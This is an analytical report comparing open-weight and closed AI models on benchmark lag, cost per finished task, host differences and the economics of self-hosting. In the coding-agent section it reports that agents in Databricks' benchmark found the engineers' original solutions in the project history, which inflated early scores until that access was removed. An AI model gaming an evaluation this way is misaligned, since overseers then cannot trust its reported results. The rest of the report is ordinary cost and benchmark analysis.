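Open models also trail at interpreting images. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in September open models were about seven months behind at following furniture assembly from photographs. The test used only 60 photos from three pieces of furniture, but models' scores on it had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag can mean a much lower score.

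### Are open models tuned to the tests?

Sceptics suspect that developers of open models train them to do well on public benchmarks, which would make the scores overstate how well the models handle new work. A developer can do this without cheating, by choosing training exercises that resemble the tests. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could have a similar effect if the outputs cover familiar tasks better than unusual ones.

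If the suspicion is right, open models should do worse on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The estimate uses about 110 results, six or seven per benchmark, and the private tests may simply have harder tasks. But Epoch also accepts that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and thinks its own estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

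Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of its index that uses private tests or hidden answers to 60% in October. The company reports that the open models' gap widened from 3 points to 12. This fits the suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the company also added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three at the same time, and harder public tests had already widened the gap in June.

AA-Briefcase provides the best evidence against the suspicion. Its tasks are entirely private, and K3 still came second, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Under the current rules, all the AI judges are closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so any bias towards related models would hurt open models such as K3. Artificial Analysis uses a panel of three judges to reduce that risk.

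Tests of cyber ability, the skill of finding and exploiting software flaws, fall in between. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found the best open models four to seven months behind, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October. These figures are closer to the LessWrong post's result for public tests than for private ones. The evidence suggests that public benchmarks understate open models' lag by a few months, though the best open models still do well on at least some unseen tasks.

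This problem can also affect closed models and ratings based on user votes. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that Arena ratings may partly reflect adaptation to the site, because some developers can try out several versions of a model there before publishing one. It also cites a review of nine benchmarks that found that between 2% and 42% of the questions on each were invalid. A gap of a point or two between models on such a test may come from bad questions.

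New private tests don't necessarily represent ordinary work either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They chose fields where the strongest models should make the most difference, and say Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many other tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their test despite doing badly at software engineering, while Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index. If even the ranking of the leading closed models depends on the mix of tasks, a buyer can't assume that an average score will predict results in a particular office.

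### Blind trials on the buyer's own work

A buyer can settle the question for one job by running both models on it. The buyer takes a sample of real tasks, gives both models the same instructions, removes the models' names from the results and asks the people who would use the work which results are acceptable. Those people also record how long they spend fixing the rest. Uber's benchmark for its code reviewer was similar, but it scored accuracy instead of asking people for blind judgments.

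The trial should use the host the company plans to buy from. Hosts sometimes compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, or use different settings, and either can make the model less accurate. Artificial Analysis launched an Endpoint Accuracy Index in August to measure how much accuracy a model loses on different hosts. This problem mainly affects buyers of open models, because closed models have fewer sellers.

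The number of tasks matters too. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed for each model is roughly:

tasks = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. To tell a 95% success rate from a 90% one, a company needs about 430 tasks per model. To tell 85% from 65%, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Ergo on Amazon's test, it needs about 70. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces these numbers somewhat. With 50 tasks each, the margin of error around a five-point difference is about ten points either way, so a company can easily pick the wrong model from an informal trial. If failures are cheap to fix, a difference too small to detect with 70 tasks may not be worth paying for, but if a single failure could cost thousands of dollars, the company has good reason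 to run the larger trial.

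## What a finished task costs

A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per finished task, because it may use more tokens, need more attempts or leave more work for the people who check its output. In most published comparisons from 2025 and 2026, open models cost between a third and 95% less than closed models of similar quality, but in a few they cost more.

### The parts of the bill

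The charge for one attempt at a task has three parts:

charge per attempt = (fresh input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Output includes any reasoning the model generates before its answer. Someone, or some program, then has to check the result, and the model has to try again if the result isn't good enough:

cost per finished task = number of attempts × (charge per attempt + cost of a check)

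If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts is one divided by that chance.

Suppose an open model costs a fifth as much per token as a closed one, uses three times as many tokens per attempt, and needs an average of 1.5 attempts where the closed model needs one. If checking the results is free, a finished task costs 1/5 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as much with the open model, a saving of 10% despite the 80% discount per token.

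Even that may be too generous to the open model, since failed attempts can use more tokens than successful ones. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports this pattern in open models, which tried more approaches on the problems they got wrong. If failed attempts in the example used 50% more tokens than successful ones, the open model would cost 5% more than the closed one.

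Extra attempts cost much more when people check the results. If the closed model costs $1.00 a task and someone earning $90 an hour spends two minutes on each result, each check costs $3.00. A finished task then costs $4.00 with the closed model and $5.40 with the open one, of which $4.50 is for checks.

Checking a model's answers can easily cost more than the model does. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 questions about cancer treatment. They estimated that a cancer specialist would need about 67 hours to review the scoring of every answer, at two minutes each. At $90 an hour, which is low for a doctor, the review would cost about $6,000. The most expensive model answered all the questions for $38.60, which is less than the roughly $60 saved by making the review 1% faster.

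An agent's cost depends on the number of steps as well as the amount of new text, because each step sends the whole history back to the model. If each step adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total input the model processes.

Suppose each step adds 4,000 tokens of fresh input and 1,000 of output. At December 2026 prices, and ignoring any charge for writing to the cache, a 20-step job costs $1.63 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.55 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Kimi needs 40 steps, the cost rises to $1.50, more than half of it for cached input. The saving falls from 66% to 8% because cached input costs the same with both models.

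### How many tokens open models use

Open reasoning models have tended to use more tokens than closed ones. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a comparison by Nous Research, which develops open models itself, found that they used 1.5 to 4 times as many, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. A model with open weights doesn't have to use more tokens, though. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models produce very short reasoning, and Nous suggests that other developers use them as a reference.

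Whether the extra tokens cancel the discount depends on its size. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy used in inference, found that Chinese developers charged between a third and a thirtieth as much for output as American ones in April 2026. A model at a third of the price loses its advantage once it uses three times as many tokens, while one at a thirtieth can use 29 times as many and still cost slightly less.

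*OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found both outcomes when it gave models 200 problems in maths, programming and science and counted every output token. The table pairs open and closed models with similar accuracy, using results from a 2026 revision of the paper. The costs cover output only.

| Model | Weights | Correct | Average output tokens | Cost of 200 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
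| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum reasoning | Open | 82.5% | 83,585 | $4.70 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Closed | 82.0% | 3,177 | $9.50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 75.0% | 42,243 | $29.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 76.0% | 3,263 | $7.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 41.5% | 3,776 | $0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 44.5% | 1,615 | $1.00 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4, but its price per token was about 53 times lower, so it cost half as much. Kimi K2.6 used 13 times as many tokens as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its price per token was only about 3.4 times lower, so it cost nearly four times as much. DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro also cost more than GPT-5.4 ($12.60 versus $9.50) and was slightly less accurate.

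The test probably exaggerates the gap in token use on ordinary workloads. Du and colleagues chose the problems on which the models' outputs differed most in length, and they compared DeepSeek at its highest reasoning setting with GPT-5.4 at a middle one.

Small open models aren't necessarily economical either. The 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 used 4.4 times as many tokens as the 397-billion-parameter version and got 21.5% of the problems right, compared with 67.5% for the larger model. Closed models also vary a lot in how many tokens they use. Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly as accurate as Opus 4.6 with about a quarter of the tokens, which cut the cost of the run by 74%, from $143 to $37.

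Buyers can control some of this cost through the reasoning-effort setting. GPT-5.5 solved 86% of the problems at medium effort for $28 and 90% at the highest effort for $80. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) warns that the default setting differs between models, even those from the same provider. A company that switches models without setting the effort may pay for more reasoning than it intended.

### When the cheaper model costs more

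Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared the cost of running eight reasoning models on nine sets of questions, including contest maths, programming, science and open-ended chat. In 21.8% of the comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. A revised version of the paper covers 12 tasks, including work by agents, and reports a figure of 32%.

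Reasoning tokens caused most of the reversals. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills as if reasoning were free, 70% of the reversals disappeared. On one maths problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached the right answer, but GPT-5.2 generated 1,023 tokens and Gemini generated 12,335, so Gemini cost 2.5 times as much despite its lower price per token.

The most striking reversals were between closed models, and the study included only two open ones, so critics of open models could easily misuse this result. The table gives each model's list price (the sum of its input and output prices per million tokens) and the total cost of running it on all nine sets of questions.

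| Model | Weights | List price | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Open | $1.50 | $23 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Closed | $2.25 | $53 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | $3.50 | $643 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | $3.60 | $290 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | $14.00 | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | $15.75 | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $30.00 | $768 |

MiniMax M2.5 had the lowest list price and the lowest total bill. In ten of the twelve pairs of an open and a closed model, the model with the lower list price also had the lower bill. Both exceptions involved Kimi. It cost less than half as much as Gemini 3 Flash despite a slightly higher list price, and nearly eight times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a higher list price but seems to have answered without extended reasoning. More often, the open model's discount was smaller on the total bill than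 by list price. Kimi was 77% cheaper than GPT-5.2 by list price but only 45% cheaper on the total bill.

These bills don't reflect accuracy, which *The Price of Thinking* analysed separately from cost, so a low bill may include many wrong answers. They also don't show how much the cost of a single question can vary. When Chen and colleagues sent the same question to the same model repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7, so a buyer can't learn much about costs from a few trial requests.

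### Accuracy and cost on the same questions

Several studies measured accuracy and cost together. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of running models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price per token any host charged. As of November 2025, open models gave most of the best results at low and medium cost, while closed models mostly had the lowest error rates. The study included too few open models to make the same comparison on real software problems.

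For the oncology study, Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,586 questions based on American treatment guidelines and 419 based on published cases of colorectal cancer. A program scored the answers, and two oncologists agreed with 93% of the judgments they reviewed.

| Model | Weights | Cost of the run | Guideline questions correct | Score on patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Open | $2.07 | 32.2% | 20.7 |
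| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Disputed | $2.26 | 31.8% | 27.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | $3.17 | 31.5% | 23.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | Open | $3.73 | 32.5% | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | $9.63 | 23.0% | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $10.29 | 27.7% | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | $16.03 | 15.8% | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | $20.68 | 37.2% | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | $38.60 | 30.2% | 25.0 |

Zhang and colleagues count Qwen 3.6-Plus as open, but *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a study of citation errors, lists it as closed.

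GLM-5, the open model, cost about one-nineteenth as much as GPT-5.5 and did slightly better on the guideline questions, although the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's list prices were only 7 to 13 times higher, so it must also have used more tokens, which increased GLM-5's cost advantage.

On the guideline questions, GLM-5 cost less and got more answers right than six of the nine models: GPT-5.5, both Gemini models, MiniMax M2.7, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6-Plus. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost five times as much to run as GLM-5, even though its list prices were lower for both input and output. Price per token can be as misleading for choosing among open models as it is for choosing between open and closed ones.

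The ranking changes on the patient cases, where GLM-5 scored lower than GPT-5.5. The newer GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5.5 on both parts for $3.73, so the results still support using a cheap open model, but only the newer version. The patient-case scores are also harder to interpret, because they measure agreement with the treatment doctors gave, and published cases tend to be unusual.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was significantly better than every other model on the guideline questions. It cost 5.5 times as much as GLM-5.1, but answered about 75 more questions correctly for the extra $17, or roughly 23 cents per additional correct answer. If a correct answer is worth even a minute of a doctor's time, Claude is the better buy. Still, none of the models was fit to work unsupervised. For 42% of the questions, none of the nine models gave a correct answer, so retrying or switching between them wouldn't finish those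 tasks at any price.

### US government evaluations

The US government's evaluations show how quickly a cost comparison can change. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the result and quoted the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". The department wanted to promote American models, but its next evaluation was more favorable to DeepSeek.

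CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was about as capable and didn't cost much more per token. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparison used only tasks that both models solved, so it left out money spent on failed attempts.

CAISI used DeepSeek's standard prices of $1.74 for uncached input and $3.48 for output. The oncology study, which ran in May 2026, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenRouter at a quarter of those prices, $0.435 and $0.87. *Position* notes that the model was temporarily discounted that spring. At the lower prices, DeepSeek would probably have been cheaper on all seven benchmarks. Because DeepSeek has since retired the model, the result is mainly useful as a warning about promotional prices.

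Government evaluations of Kimi models don't compare costs. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for performance and censorship, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking ability. The K3 assessment does show how much success rates can matter on long tasks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. At those rates, a security team testing its own network would save money with K3 only if each attempt cost less than about a seventh as much as an attempt with a closed model. One success in ten is too little data for a firm estimate, but a discount of half or two thirds wouldn't be enough.

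### Coding agents

The best evidence on paid work comes from Databricks, which tested coding agents on changes its own engineers had made to a codebase of several million lines. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues rewrote each change as a task, removed the original tests, and later ran those tests on the agent's code. Early scores looked too good. The team found that agents could find the engineers' solutions in the project's history, so it cut off access to that history.

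The open model GLM 5.2 cost $1.28 a task, 34% less than Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.94, with no statistically significant difference in quality. Databricks has some interest in the result because it serves GLM to its customers, but it also sells access to closed models.

Claude Sonnet 5 was cheaper per token than Opus 4.8 but cost more per completed task. Opus cost about 1.7 times as much per token, but Sonnet used 1.9 times as many tokens and averaged $2.09 a task. Sonnet also completed fewer of the tasks, 81% compared with 87% for Opus. Dividing cost by success rate gives $2.58 per completed task for Sonnet and $2.23 for Opus.

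A company could save more by changing its harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, than by replacing Opus with GLM. Gaba and colleagues found that the same model could cost more than twice as much in one harness as in another, with the same quality. A simple harness called Pi sent about a third as much context per turn as Claude Code or Codex. Researchers at imec, a Belgian research centre, also found that the harness made little difference to success. Two open models solved between 44% and 53% of 64 coding tasks, whichever of the three harnesses they ran in.

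Smaller open models are a riskier choice for coding. In imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, a model that fits on a single graphics processor solved about a third of 64 tasks, while a frontier model solved 40. The largest open model matched the frontier model but needed a far more expensive server. If a task is beyond a small model's ability, retrying it raises the cost without solving the task.

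Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, and Fireworks, which hosts open models, measured the cost per successful task of ten open and closed models. They used 40 command-line tasks, for a total of 2,400 runs. They concluded that buyers should choose a model by its cost per success, not by whether it is open or closed. Fireworks would presumably have welcomed a clear win for open models, which makes the conclusion more credible.

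### The same model on different hosts

An open model's cost and quality also depend on who runs it. Hosts process many customers' requests in batches. In a larger batch, each read of the model's weights produces more tokens, so each token costs less, but every customer waits longer. A low price may therefore come with slow replies, which matters more for a customer service agent than for a job that runs overnight.

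Hosts can also save money by storing the weights less precisely. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight and half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the compressed version needs fewer processors. Rounding the weights changes the model's calculations slightly, and small errors can build up over a long chain of reasoning. If a host's version succeeds 87% of the time and the original 90%, the buyer has 30% more failures to deal with.

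Limits on output length are another risk. Zhang and colleagues capped replies at 8,192 tokens, and for eight of the nine models this cut short and failed fewer than 1% of answers. But DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged ten times that cap on the OckBench problems. A host with a similar cap would cut off many of those answers and still charge for the tokens.

For agents, the biggest difference may be the price of cached input. On the agent mix used earlier, in which 90% of tokens are cached input, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $0.54 per million tokens at Moonshot's prices. It would cost $2.16 at a host that charged the same for fresh input and output but gave no discount for cached input, more than the $1.62 that Claude Fable 5.2 costs with caching. The effect is milder in published prices. Doubleword's rates for DeepSeek V4-Flash-0731 were 66% below DeepSeek's on a mix of three input tokens to one output token,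 but only 22% below on the agent mix.

A buyer can check a host's accuracy by running a benchmark and comparing the result with the developer's published score. When CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented processors, it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out mistakes in the set-up. That benchmark has 198 questions, so a score near 90% has a margin of error of about four points either way. A buyer can therefore detect a badly configured host this way, but would often miss a loss of two or three points.

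### Where the saving survives

The table lists comparisons in which an open and a closed model performed about equally well. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives per-task costs of $0.03 and $0.05 on Artificial Analysis' index. Because these figures are rounded to the nearest cent, the true saving could be from about 20% to 55%.

| Work | Open model | Closed model | Cost of the open model |
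|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer guideline questions | GLM-5 | GPT-5.5 | 95% lower |
| Reasoning problems, low accuracy | Gemma 4 31B | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% lower |
| Reasoning problems, high accuracy | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.4 | 51% lower |
| Artificial Analysis index | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | GPT-5.6 Luna | about 40% lower |
| Coding in a large codebase | GLM 5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% lower |
| Reasoning problems, high accuracy | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 | 33% higher |
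| Reasoning problems, fairly high accuracy | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 280% higher |

The saving should be safest on short, simple tasks that need little reasoning, such as sorting messages into categories. *How Are Citations Wrong?* gives some support for this, since the best open and closed models nearly tied at sorting citation errors into detailed categories, with scores of 79.5 and 80.0. When the researchers reduced the categories to two, every model scored above 93, and reasoning improved a related measure by only 1.4 points on average. A buyer could turn reasoning off for such a task. Each model would then process the same text and return a short label, so token counts would be similar and the buyer would keep most of the list-price discount.

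Users can reasonably expect an open model to save them about a third on routine coding with good automatic tests, though this estimate is based mainly on one company's results. Savings are much less certain on hard reasoning and long agent jobs, where a mid-priced open model can use enough extra tokens to cancel out its lower price. If people have to check every result, the model's price hardly matters unless the open and closed models are almost equally accurate.

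The saving also depends on which closed model the buyer would otherwise use. GLM-5 looks like a bargain next to GPT-5.5, but a buyer replacing a cheap closed model saves less. The saving over GPT-5.6 Luna may already be gone, because its successor, GPT-6 Luna, has lower list prices than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. None of these comparisons includes the current leaders, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

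Public records of cost per accepted result would settle much of what remains uncertain. For each task, a useful record would list the model, host, harness and reasoning setting, the token count by type, the number of attempts, the minutes people spent checking the work, and whether they accepted it. Databricks already publishes data on spending by thousands of companies, but it values their tokens at list prices and doesn't report whether the work was good. Its chart of cost per coding task comes from its own benchmark.

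The records would also need to include some tasks assigned to models at random. Companies tend to give expensive models their hardest work, so a simple average would make those models look like worse value than they are. A company that already uses both kinds could randomly assign a small share of its ordinary tasks to one or the other and publish the results without revealing the work.

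## What it costs to run a model on one's own hardware

A company that runs a model on its own hardware pays for the machines and staff even when the model is idle. Self-hosting therefore saves money only if the machines stay busy, and in most companies they don't. How busy they have to be depends mainly on what hosting providers charge for the same model. The better reasons to self-host are usually that a company can't send its data elsewhere or needs a model that won't change.

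### What a company needs

All of a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processors that run it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fits on a single GPU. A 70-billion-parameter model may need four GPUs, or one if its weights are compressed, according to Red Hat (2026), which sells software for self-hosting.

Kimi K3 needs far more memory. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, explains that K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, about 25 gigabytes more than the 1.536 terabytes of memory in a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. K3 stores some of its weights at higher precision, so a buyer who allows half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters will get 1.4 terabytes and wrongly conclude that the server is big enough. Eight of the newer B300s can hold the weights and leave about 743 gigabytes free, which the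 server needs for the text it is processing. K3 uses only a small part of its weights for any one token, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may use a different part.

Hardware for leading models is also getting more expensive as the models grow. MWS Cloud, a Russian cloud company, estimated that the minimum set of Nvidia processors needed to run a leading model cost 2.8 times as much on average in 2026 as in 2025, according to Открытые системы's *Стоимость развертывания LLM за год выросла почти втрое* (2026).

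The company also needs serving software, such as the free program vLLM, which lets the processors work on many requests at once. The wrong settings can make a model perform much worse without alerting the company. Kummer's *It's Time to Deploy* describes using K3 on rented GPUs to look for warning signs in American companies' regulatory filings. With basic settings, K3 found 42% of the known warning signs. The software had forced it to start every answer in a structured format, so it skipped its reasoning. With Moonshot's recommended settings, K3 found 61%, close to the 64% it found through Moonshot's API.

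Someone has to install, update and repair all this. An engineer who costs $90 an hour and works 160 hours a month adds $14,400 to the monthly bill, or about $20 for every hour in the month.

Uneven demand is the other big source of expense. A company has to buy enough capacity for its busiest hour and pay for it even when demand drops overnight and at weekends. A server that runs at full capacity for 40 hours a week and sits idle the rest of the time has an average load of about 24%. imec cites average loads of 15% to 22% for companies' internal developer tools, and thinks even well-run systems rarely exceed 25% to 35%.

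### Cost per token and break-even load

The cost of a self-hosted token follows from the cost of the machine and the amount of work it does:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machine / millions of tokens it produces per hour

Suppose a server costs $20 an hour and can produce 20 million tokens an hour. At full load, a million tokens cost $1. At 10% load, it produces 2 million tokens an hour for the same $20, so a million tokens cost $10.

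The load at which self-hosting costs the same as buying from a host is:

break-even load = cost per million tokens at full load / host's price per million tokens

The company breaks even at 50% load if a host charges $2 per million tokens for the same model, but it can't break even at any load if the host charges $0.80. Adding a full-time engineer roughly doubles the hourly cost to $40, so the company needs 100% load to match the $2 price.

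Hosts can keep their machines busy more easily than a single company can because they serve many customers. If competition pushes a host's price down to its costs, a company that pays the same for hardware has to keep its machines as busy as the host does to match that price. Self-hosting should therefore save the most on models that few hosts sell or that hosts sell at a high margin.

Red Hat points out that if faster software raises a server's capacity by 25% but the team has no more work for it, the cost per token stays the same. To lower that cost, the team has to find more work, such as overnight batch jobs, or give up some of the hardware.

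### Small models

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B changes with load on one Nvidia H100 processor at $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The costs below are the total cost of processing input and output, divided by the number of output tokens.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
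|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | $1.54 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.56 seconds |

The same model on the same processor cost 24 times as much per token at one request per second as at full load. But the lowest cost comes with a wait long enough to annoy chatbot users. Patil set a limit of 0.3 seconds on the wait for 99% of requests, and also limited the delay between tokens. The highest load tested that met both limits was 25 requests per second, where the cost per token was 18% above the minimum. For Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model, the same limits raised the cost by 91%.

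The cost at full load looks typical for cheap models. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, gives a range of $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on fully used rented hardware.

Patil compares these costs with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model. A cheap closed model is a fairer comparison. GPT-6 Luna would cost $0.70 for a million output tokens and the two million input tokens that go with them, at December 2026 prices. Llama on the H100 becomes cheaper than this only above about 11 requests per second, or roughly 950,000 requests a day. Even this figure understates the cost of self-hosting, because the cloud rented out H100s in pairs and Patil counted only half the rent. But Patil also switched off caching, so a company whose requests share a lot of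 text could have lower costs.

A widely available graphics card can look like a much better deal. The $2,000 Nvidia RTX 5090 runs EXAONE 4.0 32B at 200 tokens per second. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the card would pay for itself in just over two months by replacing GPT-5's API.

That result depends on the card running at full speed throughout working hours, producing about 127 million tokens a month. But Pan and colleagues describe small businesses as using fewer than 10 million a month. At 10 million tokens, with their mix of input and output, the GPT-5 bill would be about $71 a month, so the card would take at least 28 months to pay for itself. They also leave out staff costs, and $71 would pay for only 47 minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. GPT-6 Luna would now process the same tokens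 for about $3.70 a month. A small business is very unlikely to save money by buying the card.

The same study prices sixteen Nvidia A100 processors for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, at $240,000. They would take 69 months to pay for themselves compared with paying for GPT-5's API, or 8.7 months compared with the much more expensive Claude 4 Opus. Adding one full-time engineer would raise the Claude figure to 18 months. The hardware would then never pay for itself compared with GPT-5, because the engineer would cost four times as much as the API.

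### Kimi K3 on a rented server

Kummer rented eight B300 GPUs for $56.79 an hour. Running K3 at full load, they produced 5,240 output tokens per second, or 18.9 million an hour, at a cost of $3.01 per million. Moonshot charged $15 per million, so for output tokens, renting broke even at about 20% of full load.

Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro costs only $10 per million output tokens, and its weights need as much memory as K3's. If it runs at the same speed as K3, the break-even load rises to 30%. The break-even load is much higher for agents, because they mostly reread cached text, which Moonshot sells cheaply. Kummer measured full-load costs of $0.73 per million tokens for fresh input and about $0.35 for cached input. The table combines these figures using the earlier token mixes and assumes that the processing times for each type of token add up.

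| Work | Rented server at full load, per million tokens | Moonshot's price for K3.1 Pro | Break-even load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | $3.01 | $10.00 | 30% |
| Three input tokens to one output token | $1.30 | $4.00 | 33% |
| Agent mix, 90% cached input | $0.43 | $0.54 | 80% |

Few companies could keep a server 80% busy day and night, and Kummer's own tests fell far short of that. Six test runs sharing the server cost $6.00 each, compared with $2.24 through the API. If other work had filled the server, each run would have cost about $1.40. Kummer says self-hosting cost about 14 times as much per token as the API at this load, but the costs per run work out to only 2.7 times as much.

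Spheron tested K3.1 Pro on the same type of server with 64 simultaneous requests and measured 2,073 output tokens per second at a cost of $6.65 per million, so even that much traffic leaves a lot of the server's capacity unused. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that also sells K3 by the token, estimates that a cheaper server with eight AMD processors costs about $27,800 a month. The server would need to produce about 1.8 billion output tokens a month to match K3's price of $15 per million, or 2.8 billion to match K3.1 Pro's $10.

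Rental prices vary enough to change the answer. In July 2026, renting a B300 cost an average of $8.69 an hour on demand and $3.18 as spot capacity, which the owner can take back without notice. At the spot price, Kummer's output cost would fall to about $1.35 per million tokens. But the model needs all eight processors, so losing any one of them stops the service.

A company whose work can wait can do better by saving up jobs, renting a server for an hour, running it at full load and then shutting it down. Kummer cut K3's loading time from 31 minutes to 11 and the cost of starting the server to about $20. Including startup, an hour at full load costs about $77, or $4.07 per million output tokens, well below Moonshot's price.

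Large operators pay much less for the same hardware. A major cloud company that owns its B300s pays about $2.26 an hour for each, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*, less than a third of what Kummer paid. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* estimates that at this rate a million tokens of coding-agent traffic cost $0.10, counting both input and output. If hosts charged anything close to that, a company with one rented server couldn't match their price at any load.

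Self-hosting can also be faster. K3 generated 77 to 101 tokens per second for a single request on Kummer's server, compared with about 32 through the API. But at full load, each request slowed to between 20 and 27 tokens per second.

### Buying hardware for coding agents

imec compared the cost of owning, renting and using an API for the same 64 coding tasks. Its ownership costs spread the purchase price over five years and leave out electricity, maintenance and staff. The break-even loads compare each option with the API price, assuming the company pays for the hardware around the clock.

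| Model and processors | API | Owned, at full load | Rented, at full load | Break-even load if owned | Break-even load if rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B, one H200 | $57.67 | $0.43 | $1.62 | under 1% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, four H200s | $2.13 | $1.90 | $7.19 | 89% | impossible |
| GLM-5.2, eight B200s | $92.00 | $13.84 | $71.23 | 15% | 77% |

Most of these differences come from API prices. DeepSeek charged so little for cached input that even a company with its own processors could barely match its price. Alibaba gave no discount on cached input for Qwen, although up to 98% of a coding agent's input can be cached. The first row therefore greatly overstates what a company could expect to save compared with using a well-priced host.

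The 15% break-even load for GLM-5.2 looks achievable, but imec left out the cost of staff. One full-time engineer for that server would raise the break-even load to about 51%. If existing staff could run it in a fifth of one engineer's time, the break-even load would be 22%, just below the load on a server that is fully busy only during office hours. Replacing the hardware after three years instead of five would raise GLM-5.2's break-even load without staff from 15% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash would no longer break even at any load.

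These costs also depend on the company running the most economical number of tasks at once. With eight coding sessions running, GLM-5.2 already took about three times as long per task as Claude did through Anthropic's API. If programmers spend more time waiting, the cost of their time could easily exceed a saving of a few dollars.

### From trying a model to running it in production

The work of running a model may explain why many companies try open models without putting them into production. The research company SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. So about 40% of all the developers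 had an open model in production, and about 45% had a closed one.

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using them | 79% | 71% |
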